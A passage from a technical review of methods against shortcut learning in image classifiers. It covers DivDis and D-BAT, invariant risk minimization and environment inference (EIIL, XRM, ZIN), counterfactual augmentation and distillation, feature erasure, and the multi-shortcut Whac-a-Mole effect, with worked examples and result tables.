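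DivDis and D-BAT work best on different mixes of unlabelled data because their objectives differ. If half the unlabelled pictures are bias-conflicting, a bird classifier and a background classifier agree half the time. Their mutual information is then zero, which is what DivDis optimizes for, but D-BAT penalizes their agreement and so pushes the new model to disagree with the background classifier more often than a bird classifier would. If every unlabelled picture is bias-conflicting, the two classifiers always disagree. D-BAT then finds the bird classifier, but DivDis penalizes it because each classifier's prediction completely determines the other's. Benoit and colleagues proved this for a two-dimensional task and confirmed it on the pairs of digits and vehicles, where accuracy fell by up to 30 points when the mix moved away from a method's best one. As the shortcut and the label approach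 perfect correlation in the unlabelled data, both methods fall to chance accuracy.

For the Waterbirds result, Lee and colleagues used the validation images as unlabelled data, and that set is balanced by design, which is the mix that suits DivDis. Benoit and colleagues suggest estimating the mix and combining the two penalties accordingly, but an estimate of how often the shortcut fails is itself knowledge about the shortcut.

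Another danger, according to Pagliardini and colleagues, is that the method can add a new shortcut if the unlabelled pictures look different from the training pictures, for example because they come from another camera. A new model can then satisfy both demands by detecting the camera, giving the original shortcut's answer on the old camera's pictures and the opposite answer on the new one's.

### Different does not mean useful

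A large network can fit its training data and still label unseen images in any way, and most of these labellings are worthless. Benoit and colleagues prove that for *n* test images there exist 2*n* − 1 models that each get at most half the images right, even though any two of them disagree on at least half. Diversity therefore doesn't guarantee that any of the models is accurate. If two models are enough in practice, something besides diversity must be steering them towards sensible features.

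The results of these methods depend on the network's bias, and so on its architecture and pretraining. On Waterbirds with a perfect shortcut and on a dataset of household objects, replacing the best pretrained network with the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Accuracy on ImageNet did not predict which network would be best. Training up to five models instead of two did not make up the difference.

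In another experiment, Benoit and colleagues kept the training data fixed and changed only D-BAT's unlabelled data. With one set, a plain fully connected network reached 89.2% and a ResNet-18 reached 56.7%. With the other, they reached 55.4% and 77.0%. A network chosen because it did well with one set of unlabelled images may therefore be close to useless with another. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) makes the bias itself adjustable by learning a network's activation functions, which can steer a single network towards either half of a paired image.

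Benoit and colleagues assumed throughout that someone always picks the best of the trained models, so their results don't account for mistakes in choosing. Choosing takes labels, but Lee and colleagues reasonably respond that earlier methods such as *Just Train Twice* also use labelled validation data for tuning, usually far more than 16 examples. However, the labels are only used to choose between trained heads, so more of them will not help if neither head has learned the core feature, as may have happened with hair colour in CelebA.

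## Methods that keep only what holds across environments

When both the bird and the background fit the training labels, the labels alone can't determine which one a network should use. Data collected under different conditions sometimes can. Suppose cows stand in green pastures in 80% of the cow photographs from one country and 90% of those from another. Grass predicts the label "cow" in both countries, but not equally well, so its link to the label will probably change again in a third. The shape of a cow predicts the label equally well in both.

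*Invariant Risk Minimization*, which uses this example, identifies core features by this stability, whether they are simple or complex. Methods based on this idea need environment labels, such as each picture's country of origin. People usually discard this information when they pool and shuffle their data before training.

### Invariant risk minimization

The paper's simplest example has a quantity *Y* to predict, a cause *X*<sub>1</sub> and an effect *X*<sub>2</sub>:

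*Y* = *X*<sub>1</sub> + noise with variance σ<sup>2</sup>,

*X*<sub>2</sub> = *Y* + noise with variance 1.

The variance of *X*<sub>1</sub> is also σ<sup>2</sup>, which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Linear regression gives these coefficients:

| Inputs used to predict *Y* | σ<sup>2</sup> = 10 | σ<sup>2</sup> = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| *X*<sub>1</sub> alone | 1 | 1 |
| *X*<sub>2</sub> alone | 0.95 | 0.98 |
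| Both | 0.09 for *X*<sub>1</sub>, 0.91 for *X*<sub>2</sub> | 0.05 for *X*<sub>1</sub>, 0.95 for *X*<sub>2</sub> |

Only the regression on *X*<sub>1</sub> has the same coefficient in both environments. But the regression on both inputs has a lower error, so standard training produces a model that relies mainly on *X*<sub>2</sub>, and its predictions fail wherever something else changes *X*<sub>2</sub>.

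Minimizing the error in the worst environment does not help. In this example, the solution also minimizes some weighted average of the two environments' errors, and every such average favours *X*<sub>2</sub>. Group DRO avoids this problem on Waterbirds because some of its groups consist entirely of pictures in which the shortcut is wrong, but environments often contain no such group.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) instead looks for a representation of the input on which a single classifier is optimal in every environment. For the usual losses, this means examples with the same representation have the same mix of labels in every environment. A representation that ignores the input can meet this condition, so IRM also requires low error.

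The exact problem is hard to solve because it contains one optimization inside another. The practical version, IRMv1, multiplies the network's score Φ by a dummy number *w*, fixed at 1, and minimizes

Σ<sub>e</sub> [ *R<sub>e</sub>*(Φ) + λ · (d*R<sub>e</sub>*(*w*Φ) / d*w* at *w* = 1)<sup>2</sup> ],

where *R<sub>e</sub>* is the average loss in environment *e*. The derivative is zero if making all the scores slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the loss in that environment.

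The red-and-green Colored MNIST shows how the penalty works. In its two training environments, colour predicts the label correctly on 80% and 90% of the images, and shape does so on 75% in both. A classifier that uses only colour fits the pooled data best by giving its answer a probability of 0.85, which corresponds to a score *z* of 1.73. The derivative for such a classifier is *z*(*q* − *p*), where *q* is the probability it gives its answer and *p* is how often that answer is right.

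| Classifier | Average loss | Derivative, environment 1 | Derivative, environment 2 | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, *q* = 0.85 | 0.42 | 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.80) = 0.087 | 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.90) = −0.087 | 0.015 |
| Shape, *q* = 0.75 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The colour classifier has the lower loss, but the shape classifier has the lower total once λ exceeds about 19. In the paper's experiment, IRM reached 66.9% accuracy on the test images, compared with 17.1% for standard training.

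### How much the environments must differ

Two random halves of one dataset are useless as environments because they have the same distribution. For linear models, *Invariant Risk Minimization* proves that IRM finds a predictor that holds in every environment if the training environments are diverse enough and there are at least *d* − *r* + *d*/*r* of them, where *d* is the number of inputs and *r* is the rank of the representation. With 1,000 inputs and a rank of 500, the minimum is 502 environments. The paper has no such proof for nonlinear models, but reports that two environments were enough for Colored MNIST.

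Two environments are not always enough to identify which inputs are invariant. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives small examples in which two sets of inputs both look invariant across two environments, and ruling one out takes a third environment.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, argue that diversity matters more than the number of environments. They measure it by γ, which is roughly the largest difference between environments in the average value of a spurious feature, given the core features. In a linear model where the environments differ only in how the spurious features depend on the label, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

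*k*(*d* − *k*) / (*m* γ<sup>2</sup>),

where *k* is the number of core dimensions and *m* the number of environments. Halving γ therefore quadruples the number of examples needed, and at γ = 0 no amount of data is enough. The result assumes that the environments differ in every spurious direction, since a shortcut that never varies looks like a core feature.

The experiments on real images are harder to interpret. On Waterbirds, IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 74% in the low-diversity setting to 86% in the high-diversity setting. But the high-diversity setting was created by removing the bias that all the environments had shared, which made any method less likely to rely on the shortcut. Standard training improved even more, from 68% to 84%.

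### Inferring environments from a biased model

Many datasets come without environment labels. In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020), Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel propose to construct environments from the mistakes of a network trained in the standard way. Their method, EIIL, has three steps:

1. Train a reference model, usually by standard training, and freeze it.
2. Give each training example a probability of belonging to environment 1 rather than environment 2, and adjust these probabilities to make the reference model's IRM penalty as large as possible.
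3. Train a new network on the inferred environments with IRM or group DRO.

Creager and colleagues prove that if the reference model uses only the shortcut, the split that most violates invariance puts all bias-aligned examples in one environment and all bias-conflicting examples in the other. In Colored MNIST, the colour classifier would then be right on every image in one environment and wrong on every image in the other. The derivatives of its loss would be −0.26 and 1.47, making the penalty about 150 times as large as with the original environments. Shape would still match the label on 75% of the images in both environments.

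This may explain why EIIL did slightly better than IRM with the original environment labels (68.4% against 65.5%). On Waterbirds, combining EIIL with group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, while group DRO with the true group labels reached 84.6%. The reference model worked better on Waterbirds when it was only partly trained. Creager and colleagues suspect this is because networks rely mostly on easy features, such as the background, early in training.

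#### XRM

If the reference model also learns the core feature, or memorizes the exceptions, its mistakes no longer separate the groups. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, address this by making the reference model more biased. XRM works as follows:

1. Split the training data at random into two halves and train one of two twin networks on each.
2. During training, compare each example's label with the prediction of the twin that does not train on it. If that twin predicts another class with probability *p*, replace the label with the predicted class with probability (*p* − 1/*K*) · *K*/(*K* − 1), where *K* is the number of classes.
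3. After training, put every example that either twin misclassifies into one environment and the rest into the other.

Suppose one twin has not trained on a picture of a waterbird on land and gives "landbird" a probability of 0.9. With two classes, the label changes to "landbird" with probability 0.8. If it does, the other twin, which trains on the picture, learns to associate land with landbirds. When the first twin's prediction is a guess, with a probability of 0.5 for each class, the label never changes.

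Because each twin makes predictions on data it has not trained on, memorization cannot hide the exceptions. XRM needs no carefully timed stopping point, and Pezeshki and colleagues choose its settings by counting how many labels have changed by the end. It also assigns the validation examples to environments, so the final model needs no human group labels for tuning. The table shows worst-group accuracy for group DRO with three sources of groups:

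| Dataset | Class labels only | Human annotations | XRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3% | 86.5% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 68.4% | 88.3% | 89.1% |
| MultiNLI | 68.6% | 73.4% | 72.1% |
| CivilComments | 66.6% | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Colored MNIST | 9.9% | 10.1% | 69.7% |

On the first four datasets, XRM did nearly as well as human annotations or slightly better. On Colored MNIST, the human annotations are the two original environments, and Group DRO fails with them because colour predicts the label better than digit shape does in both.

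### What the reference model has to get wrong

EIIL and XRM do without environment labels by assuming that the reference model relies on the shortcut. Creager and colleagues tested this assumption by varying the share of flipped labels in Colored MNIST, which is normally 25%. Flipping fewer labels makes shape a better predictor of the label without changing how well colour predicts it.

With more than 20% of labels flipped, EIIL matched or beat IRM. With 10% to 20% flipped, it fell between IRM and standard training. Below 10%, standard training learned shape and did well, but EIIL failed because it treated shape as the shortcut. When Creager and colleagues used a hand-coded colour classifier as the reference model, EIIL did well at every noise level. EIIL's method of splitting the data therefore worked, but it depended on a reference model with the right bias.

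XRM depends more directly on the shortcut being simple. Pezeshki and colleagues expect labels to change mostly early in training and on confident mistakes, which they regard as signs of an easily learned shortcut.

### Two explanations for the same data

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that every method of this kind needs such an assumption. In their example, a label is 0 or 1, and an image has two features, shape and colour. Shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour 85%. Two different processes could have produced these data:

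| | Shape is the core feature | Colour is the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the label | Matches the shape with probability 75% | Matches the colour with probability 85% |
| Shape matches the label, environments 1 and 2 | 75%, 75% | 80%, 70% |
| Colour matches the label, environments 1 and 2 | 80%, 90% | 85%, 85% |
| Pooled data, shape and colour | 75%, 85% | 75%, 85% |

The pooled data are identical in both cases. Colour and shape are both right on 63.75% of the images, only colour is right on 21.25%, only shape on 11.25%, and neither on 3.75%. With environment labels, one can tell which feature is stable, but pooling the two environments in equal parts removes the difference between the cases.

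The general theorem uses the fact that the same joint distribution can arise in more than one order. If one process generates a shape, then a label that depends on the shape, then a colour that depends on the label, a computer can produce data with the same distribution by starting with the colour. It then draws a label with the right probability for that colour, and a shape with the right probability for that colour and label. Colour is the core feature in this second process, because Lin and colleagues count the direct causes of the label as core features. For any pooled dataset they consider, they can construct another process that gives the same distribution but makes a formerly spurious feature core.

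Therefore, no method can succeed in both cases from the images and labels alone, and Lin and colleagues ask researchers to state their assumptions explicitly. EIIL and XRM can still be useful, since one process may be far more plausible than the other.

#### The paired experiment

They built both cases from MNIST digits. In the test images, the shortcut matches the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Shape is core: training | Shape is core: test | Colour is core: training | Colour is core: test |
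|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 75.2% | 72.1% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Standard training | 86.4% | 14.5% | 86.3% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | 72.5% | 67.2% | 74.0% | 17.8% |
| Learning from Failure | 76.7% | 21.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| IRM with known environments | 71.4% | 66.4% | 84.9% | 84.7% |

On the first test set, a classifier that used only colour would score 10% and one that used only shape would score 75%. On the second, they would score 85% and 10%. Standard training scores close to the colour classifier in both cases, and EIIL scores close to the shape classifier. Their training accuracies barely change between the two cases, as expected when the training data are indistinguishable. IRM does well in both because it uses the environment labels.

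The network trained with Learning from Failure still relied mostly on colour, although the method gives extra weight to examples that a bias model fits poorly, which should have reduced that reliance. One likely reason is that a quarter of the labels disagree with the digit, so many of those examples pair a shape with the wrong label.

Pezeshki and colleagues ran a similar test with four versions, adding a pair in which shape is the stronger predictor in the pooled data.

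| Core feature | Core feature matches the label | Shortcut matches the label in training | Standard training, test accuracy | XRM with group DRO, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 85% | 37% | 71% |
| Colour | 85% | 75% | 85% | 57% |
| Shape | 85% | 75% | 67% | 82% |
| Colour | 75% | 85% | 75% | 40% |

XRM improved accuracy when shape was the core feature and reduced it when colour was. This test is less well controlled than the one by Lin and colleagues. The first two rows have the same pooled training data, as do the last two, yet no single classifier could reach both scores in either pair. Something else must have differed between the versions, perhaps the settings. Pezeshki and colleagues accept the impossibility result and recommend XRM for problems where designers want the network to ignore the feature it learns fastest.

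### Using time and place

Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, replaces environment labels with extra information *Z* that comes with many examples, such as the time or place of a photograph. ZIN learns a function that uses only *Z* to divide the examples into a chosen number of environments, two by default. This function is trained to find the division under which the current features are least stable, while the network is trained to find features that stay stable under every such division. The penalty for each environment is the amount by which a classifier fitted to that environment alone would outperform the shared one.

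This works only if *Z* meets two conditions:

- Once the core features are known, no division based on *Z* provides further information about the label.
- For every spurious feature, some division based on *Z* changes the feature's relation to the label.

Lin and colleagues prove, under some further assumptions, that ZIN selects exactly the core features if both conditions hold and fails if either does not. The first condition rules out using the label as *Z*. If one environment contained only waterbirds and the other only landbirds, even the shape of the bird would seem unstable. The proof of failure also applies when every example has its own adjustable weight, as in EIIL, because such weights can reproduce this division.

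The first condition is stricter than it may seem. If a photograph shows a bird clearly, knowing where it was taken adds no information about the kind of bird. If the bird is blurred, a photograph taken at a lake is more likely to show a waterbird, so the condition fails.

On artificial data in which the shortcut weakened over time, ZIN used the time of each example and reached 85.4% accuracy in the worst test environment. IRM with the true environments reached 85.5%, standard training 57.3% and EIIL 16.8%. To predict house prices, Lin and colleagues trained on houses built up to 1950 and tested on later ones, with the year of construction as *Z*. ZIN had a mean squared error of 0.33 averaged over the test periods, against 0.48 for standard training and 0.45 for IRM with ten-year environments.

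The choice of *Z* also mattered when they predicted land cover from satellite data, training outside Africa and testing in Africa. Standard training scored 58.3%, ZIN with climate variables 62.5%, and ZIN with latitude and longitude 66.1%. They attribute the gap between the two ZIN scores to the climate variables, which help predict vegetation directly and so violate the first condition.

On CelebA, the task was to detect smiling with gender as the shortcut, and *Z* consisted of other annotations of the same faces. With one annotation, worst-case accuracy was 47.6%, no better than standard training. With seven, it was 67.3%. IRM with gender labels reached 75.0%. One of the seven annotations was "high cheekbones", which may be partly an effect of smiling, so the result may not be a clean test of the theory.

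### Why invariance penalties fail in large networks

Even with good environment labels, a low penalty does not guarantee an invariant network. According to Creager and colleagues, *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) shows that the IRMv1 penalty has several optima on some nonlinear problems, not all of them invariant. They also cite *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) among the papers that leave the link between the penalty and invariance unclear.

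Memorization makes the problem worse. A network that has memorized its training images is right on all of them, so *p* = 1 in the formula *z*(*q* − *p*). If its score *z* is 10, then *q* is 0.99995 and the derivative is −0.0005. The derivative is equally small in every environment, so the penalty almost disappears even if the network uses the shortcut on new images. Group DRO without strong regularization failed on CelebA for a similar reason.

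Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that the problem is not specific to one penalty. They study linear classifiers and two environments, where each example has the form

label × (core vector + θ × spurious vector) + noise,

and the label is +1 or −1. The number θ sets the strength of the shortcut and differs between the environments. If there are many more dimensions than examples, there are cases in which any classifier that separates the training data with some margin almost certainly has an error of at least 50% in the worst test environment. To fit every example, the classifier must give positive weight to many examples from the environment with the stronger shortcut, and this adds the spurious vector along with the core one. An invariant classifier that separates the data does exist, but the examples are too few for any algorithm to tell it apart from the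 others.

In simulations with 900 examples, Wald and colleagues tested IRM, group DRO and three other methods. All five beat standard training with few dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, they all fitted the training data perfectly and lost their advantage, and IRM became nearly identical to standard training.

#### Fitting first and enforcing invariance later

Wald and colleagues respond by separating the two goals. They use half of the data to fit one classifier for each of the two environments, then use the other half to combine the classifiers so that positive examples get the same average score in both environments.

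Suppose that θ is 1 in one environment and 0.5 in the other. Apart from noise, the two classifiers are

core + spurious,

core + 0.5 × spurious.

Subtracting half of the first from the second removes the shortcut and leaves 0.5 × core. This stage adjusts only two numbers, which is too few to memorize the data. Wald and colleagues prove that this procedure succeeds in the same setting where every classifier that fits all the training data fails.

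They also tested the two-stage procedure on Waterbirds, with a penalty on the difference between the two backgrounds in how often the classifier missed birds of one class. For an ordinary linear classifier, the penalty stopped working at about 1,000 features, when the classifier began to fit the training data perfectly. With the two-stage procedure, the penalty reduced the difference by a modest 20% on average, however many features there were.

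Other researchers have tried to fix the penalty itself. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) also found that IRMv1 overfits and does not reliably achieve invariance. The paper proposes a method that extrapolates beyond the training environments, and supports it with tests that include overparameterized models.

Even with a better penalty, finding the invariant features may take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues construct cases in which exhaustive search can find the invariant feature from a moderate number of examples but no efficient algorithm can, if a certain sparse-recovery problem is as hard as they assume. These are worst cases, and they also identify conditions under which efficient methods work, such as when the core features are few or when simple correlations show which features vary. They therefore suggest measuring how much each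 feature's correlation with the label changes between environments before concluding that the algorithm is at fault. If the changes are small, they recommend collecting data from more varied environments rather than more data from similar ones.

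## Methods that edit the shortcut out, and the problem of several shortcuts

When designers cannot get data from more varied environments, they can create the variation themselves. For example, they can replace the lake in a photograph of a waterbird with a forest, keep the label, and train the network to give the same answer for both pictures. If the answer does not change with the background, the network is not using the background.

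Lin and colleagues proved that pooled images and labels are not enough to determine which feature is core. Editing the images supplies the missing knowledge, because anyone who replaces the background and keeps the label is stating that the background is irrelevant. This does not depend on which feature is simpler. If the network were meant to classify habitats, the designers would replace the birds instead. A person or a generative model can make the edit, but a generative model may also change the bird, so someone has to check the result.

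### Counterfactual augmentation

An edited copy of this kind is a counterfactual, which shows how the input would look if one thing about it were different. Counterfactual augmentation adds such copies to the training data.

*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) automates the process for backgrounds. People mark which patches of a few hundred images contain the object, and a second network learns from these labels to separate objects from backgrounds in the whole training set. The method then fills the holes that the objects leave and combines objects with backgrounds from other images. Unlike reweighting, it works even if no training image breaks the correlation, because it can put a waterbird from one picture on the forest background from a picture of a landbird.

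Other shortcuts, such as a patient's sex, are harder to cut out of an image. In *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026), the researchers linked sex to pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) by sampling chest X-rays selectively. They then used generative models to make one synthetic image for each real one, with the link between sex and disease reversed. Although these models had learned from the biased data, adding their images improved the classifier on unbiased test data at every strength of bias the researchers tried.

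Edits do not always help. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) tested sentence pairs that people edited by hand. Adding them to the training data improved accuracy on data from other sources, but adding a similar number of ordinary pairs worked as well, and the edited pairs sometimes made models less robust on challenge examples. The paper suggests that edits might work better if experts targeted known shortcuts.

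### Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation

Swapping backgrounds only makes sense if someone already suspects that the background is a shortcut. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023) uses the trained network to find out what to edit.

Bender and colleagues wanted to automate the counting of follicles, the structures that hold egg cells, in tissue from rat ovaries. Growing follicles have more layers of cells around the egg than primordial ones. A network trained to distinguish the two was very accurate on test images, but heat maps of the pixels it used did not show how it did so. Bender and colleagues then used a generative model to alter each image until the network changed its answer. The model turned "primordial" into "growing" by making the follicle bigger without adding cells, which showed that the network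 had been classifying by size. In a later dataset of 1,507 follicles, a rule based only on size would be right 82% of the time.

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) turns these discoveries into training data:

1. For each training image, choose a different class and generate a small, realistic change that makes the network predict that class.
2. Show the original and the edited image to a teacher, who judges whether the core feature has changed.
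3. If it has not, add the edited image to the training data with its original label.
4. Retrain the network on the enlarged data, and repeat.

An enlarged primordial follicle therefore goes back into the training data labelled "primordial". If the edit changed the cell layers, the network's new prediction is correct. The 2023 version adds these images too, with the new label, while *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) discards them.

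The teacher has to recognise a growing follicle but does not have to know the shortcut in advance. CFKD also uses the teacher's judgements to choose between networks. Validation images usually contain the shortcut too, so CFKD does not use accuracy on them. It selects the network with the highest feedback accuracy, which is the share of counterfactuals made from validation images that the teacher accepts as real changes of class.

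Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) compared a newer version with other methods in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. For the first four tasks below, they used 1,000 images and a strong shortcut. The figures are average accuracy over the four groups, a more lenient measure than worst-group accuracy. RR-ClArC penalizes a network for being sensitive to the shortcut's direction in its features.

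| Task (shortcut) | Standard training | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 51.1% | 61.3% | 52.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling (copyright tag) | 51.3% | 56.3% | 53.0% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair (gender) | 72.7% | 73.0% | 77.5% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Tumour tissue (hospital) | 55.3% | 72.6% | 71.9% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicle type (size) | 65.9% | 79.2% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

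Bender and colleagues point out that the competing methods had perfect group labels and CFKD had none. But CFKD's teacher in this comparison was a second network trained on data without the artificial correlation, and the 2023 paper acknowledges that nobody with such data would need CFKD. A human teacher also improved the network in a smaller test on the squares, though by less. When the teacher answered at random, the network's accuracy fell to chance, so the benefit comes from the teacher's judgements, not the extra images.

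The method also depends heavily on the generator. When three older generators replaced the one Bender and colleagues chose, accuracy on the tumour task was between 48.4% and 55.3%, no better than standard training. One of them failed on the squares, where the shortcut covers most of the picture, because it tends to change features that cover few pixels.

### Removing the shortcut from the features

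Instead of editing pictures, researchers can edit the numbers that a network computes from them. Suppose that the average feature vector of pictures with water differs from that of pictures with land along some direction *v*, scaled to length 1. Subtracting a feature vector's component along *v*,

*a*′ = *a* − (*a* · *v*) *v*,

gives every picture the same value in that direction, so the layers above can no longer use it.

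Subtracting the shortcut direction is safe only if the core feature's direction is at a right angle to it. Delzer and Bender (2026) warn in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that this condition may not hold for small datasets. If the cosine between the two directions is 0.6, the subtraction removes a fifth of the core feature's length. If the cosine is 0.9, it removes more than half.

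Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, added a check to this approach. They extracted logical rules from a trained network and found that the rules used background concepts such as "forest". They then fine-tuned the network with layers that remove the statistical effect of those concepts, and extracted the rules again to confirm that the concepts no longer appeared. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 63.7% to 94.4%.

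#### Sparse autoencoders

A single feature in a network often responds to both the bird and the background. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a feature vector as a longer list of numbers, most of them near zero, ideally with each number standing for one concept. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) train one on the features just before the final layer. They use a few labelled images to measure how strongly each number correlates with the shortcut, set the most correlated 1% to zero, and convert the list back into ordinary features. They leave the classifier unchanged.

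On a skin-cancer dataset where coloured bandages appear almost only beside benign growths, this raised a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 33.5% to 74.9% with 25 labelled images per group. Last-layer retraining with the same images reached 20.6%, probably because 100 images are too few to fit a new layer. Using labels for the benign images alone gave 74.3%. The results were worse for AlexNet, an older network. On Waterbirds with 200 labels per group, its worst-group accuracy was 50.3%, compared with 72.1% for subsampling.

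#### Penalizing use instead of erasing information

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping &amp; Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, leave information about the background in the features and penalize the network's reliance on it. If *s*(*a*) is the score that the upper layers compute from the features *a*, one version of their method adds

λ · average of (∇*s*(*a*) · *v*)<sup>2</sup>

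to the loss. The term in brackets measures how much the score would change if the features moved slightly along *v*, and it is zero when the background has no effect.

They tested this on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in all 2,066 training images. To find *v*, they pasted each of 64 other birds onto both backgrounds and averaged the differences between the paired feature vectors. When they applied the penalty to the last layer's features and trained the whole network, worst-group accuracy was 93% to 97.7%, depending on the version, compared with 51.6% for standard training.

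However, the direction *v* needs to be updated during training. When Fel and colleagues kept it fixed, the network learned to encode the background along a different direction that the penalty did not cover. Recomputing *v* every 100 training steps solved this.

Erasure can also hide a shortcut from linear classifiers but leave it available to nonlinear ones. One common erasure method makes the average features of land and water pictures equal, which defeats any linear classifier. Suppose a feature is always 0 for land, and is −1 or +1 equally often for water. Both averages are 0, yet squaring the feature separates the two perfectly. When Fel and colleagues applied this method to a middle layer, a linear classifier could barely detect the background there, but a nonlinear one still could. Two layers later, a linear classifier could detect it again.

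One medical test used a language model to find the shortcut. The task, as in the DivDis experiment, was to detect a collapsed lung without relying on the chest drain. Here, a drain appeared in every training X-ray labeled as a collapsed lung and in no others. A sparse autoencoder produced 120 candidate features, and the language model rated how likely each was to be a spurious cue. Standard training reached 33.3% worst-group accuracy, and training on data balanced by drain reached 56.0%. Several versions of the method that penalized the features the language model picked matched or slightly exceeded the balanced result.

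This procedure was not fully autonomous, because the X-rays used to turn the chosen features into directions and the validation images used for tuning were both balanced by whether a drain was present. The test set had 25 patients per group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

### UrbanCars and the Whac-a-Mole effect

Most of these experiments involve one shortcut, but real photographs usually contain several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture shows a car on an urban or country background with another object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the car in 95% of the training images, independently of each other.

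Within each class, both shortcuts are right in 90.25% of the images, only the first is right in 4.75%, only the second is right in 4.75%, and both are wrong in 0.25%. Subsampling all the groups to equal size would leave 1% of the images. Each further shortcut of this strength would make the rarest group 20 times smaller.

Li and colleagues subtract the model's average accuracy, weighted by each group's frequency in the training data, from its accuracy in a given group, so −15.3 means 15.3 points below the average.

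| Method | Only the background misleads | Only the object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO, both sets of labels | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Just Train Twice, first network trained for 1 epoch | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, first network trained for 2 epochs | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
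| Last Layer Ensemble | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

Group DRO with background labels nearly removed the network's dependence on the background, but the gap for misleading objects more than doubled. With object labels, the object gap shrank and the background gap grew. Li and colleagues call this trade-off the Whac-a-Mole effect. Using labels for both shortcuts prevented it.

Methods that treat whatever is learned first as the shortcut had the same problem, because the network learned the two shortcuts at different times. After one epoch, its answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6% of the time. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. The mistakes after one epoch were therefore mostly on pictures with a misleading background, and correcting them increased the reliance on objects. One more epoch reversed the pattern. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of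 NTK* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a measure of how easily a network learns a feature misses any shortcut the network learns after another one.

#### The watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found a naturally occurring shortcut in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, and networks use it to recognise cartons. Adding a similar watermark to all the test images lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%.

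The ImageNet results give only weak evidence that training on images with altered textures, a remedy for reliance on texture, makes models rely more on the watermark. Adding the watermark raised accuracy on the carton class by 30 points after standard training and by 36 after the texture remedy, but ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the difference is three images. Over all classes, the watermark lowered accuracy by 25.4 points after standard training and by 25.9 after the remedy. UrbanCars provides much stronger evidence for the Whac-a-Mole effect.

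#### A final layer for each edit

The Last Layer Ensemble handles several known shortcuts by using a different kind of image edit for each. Training one classifier on all the edits together can work badly because an edit that hides one shortcut may make another more prominent. The method therefore trains a separate final layer on each kind of edited image and another on unedited images, all using the same features. An additional classifier learns to predict which kind of edit an image resembles, and its predictions set the weight of each final layer at test time.

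On UrbanCars, this reduced all three gaps to less than six points and left average accuracy at 96.7%, against 97.6% for standard training. The method needs no shortcut labels on the training images, but someone has to list every shortcut and provide an edit for it. The UrbanCars edits swap the same backgrounds and objects that Li and colleagues used to build the images.

### When covering one shortcut makes a group worse

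Alavi (2026) explains the Whac-a-Mole effect mathematically in *Peel, Don't Whack*. The theory concerns a linear classifier with one core feature and several shortcuts. Each feature points to one of two equally common classes, and given the true class, the features are right or wrong independently of one another. Edits cover a shortcut if they set it at random in every training image.

With unlimited data, logistic regression learns to treat the features as weighted votes. A feature that is right with probability *u* gets a vote of

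log(*u* / (1 − *u*)),

its log-odds. A covered shortcut is right half the time, so its vote is log 1 = 0. For a group in which the core feature is right, the margin is

core vote + votes of uncovered shortcuts that are right − votes of uncovered shortcuts that mislead,

and the classifier gets the group right exactly when the margin is positive.

Suppose the core feature is right 90% of the time, shortcut one 95% and shortcut two 85%. Their votes are 2.20, 2.94 and 1.73. The next table shows each group's margin for every choice of shortcuts to cover.

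| Group | Nothing covered | Two covered | One covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shortcut misleads | 6.88 | 5.14 | 3.93 | 2.20 |
| Only one misleads | 0.99 | −0.75 | 3.93 | 2.20 |
| Only two misleads | 3.41 | 5.14 | 0.46 | 2.20 |
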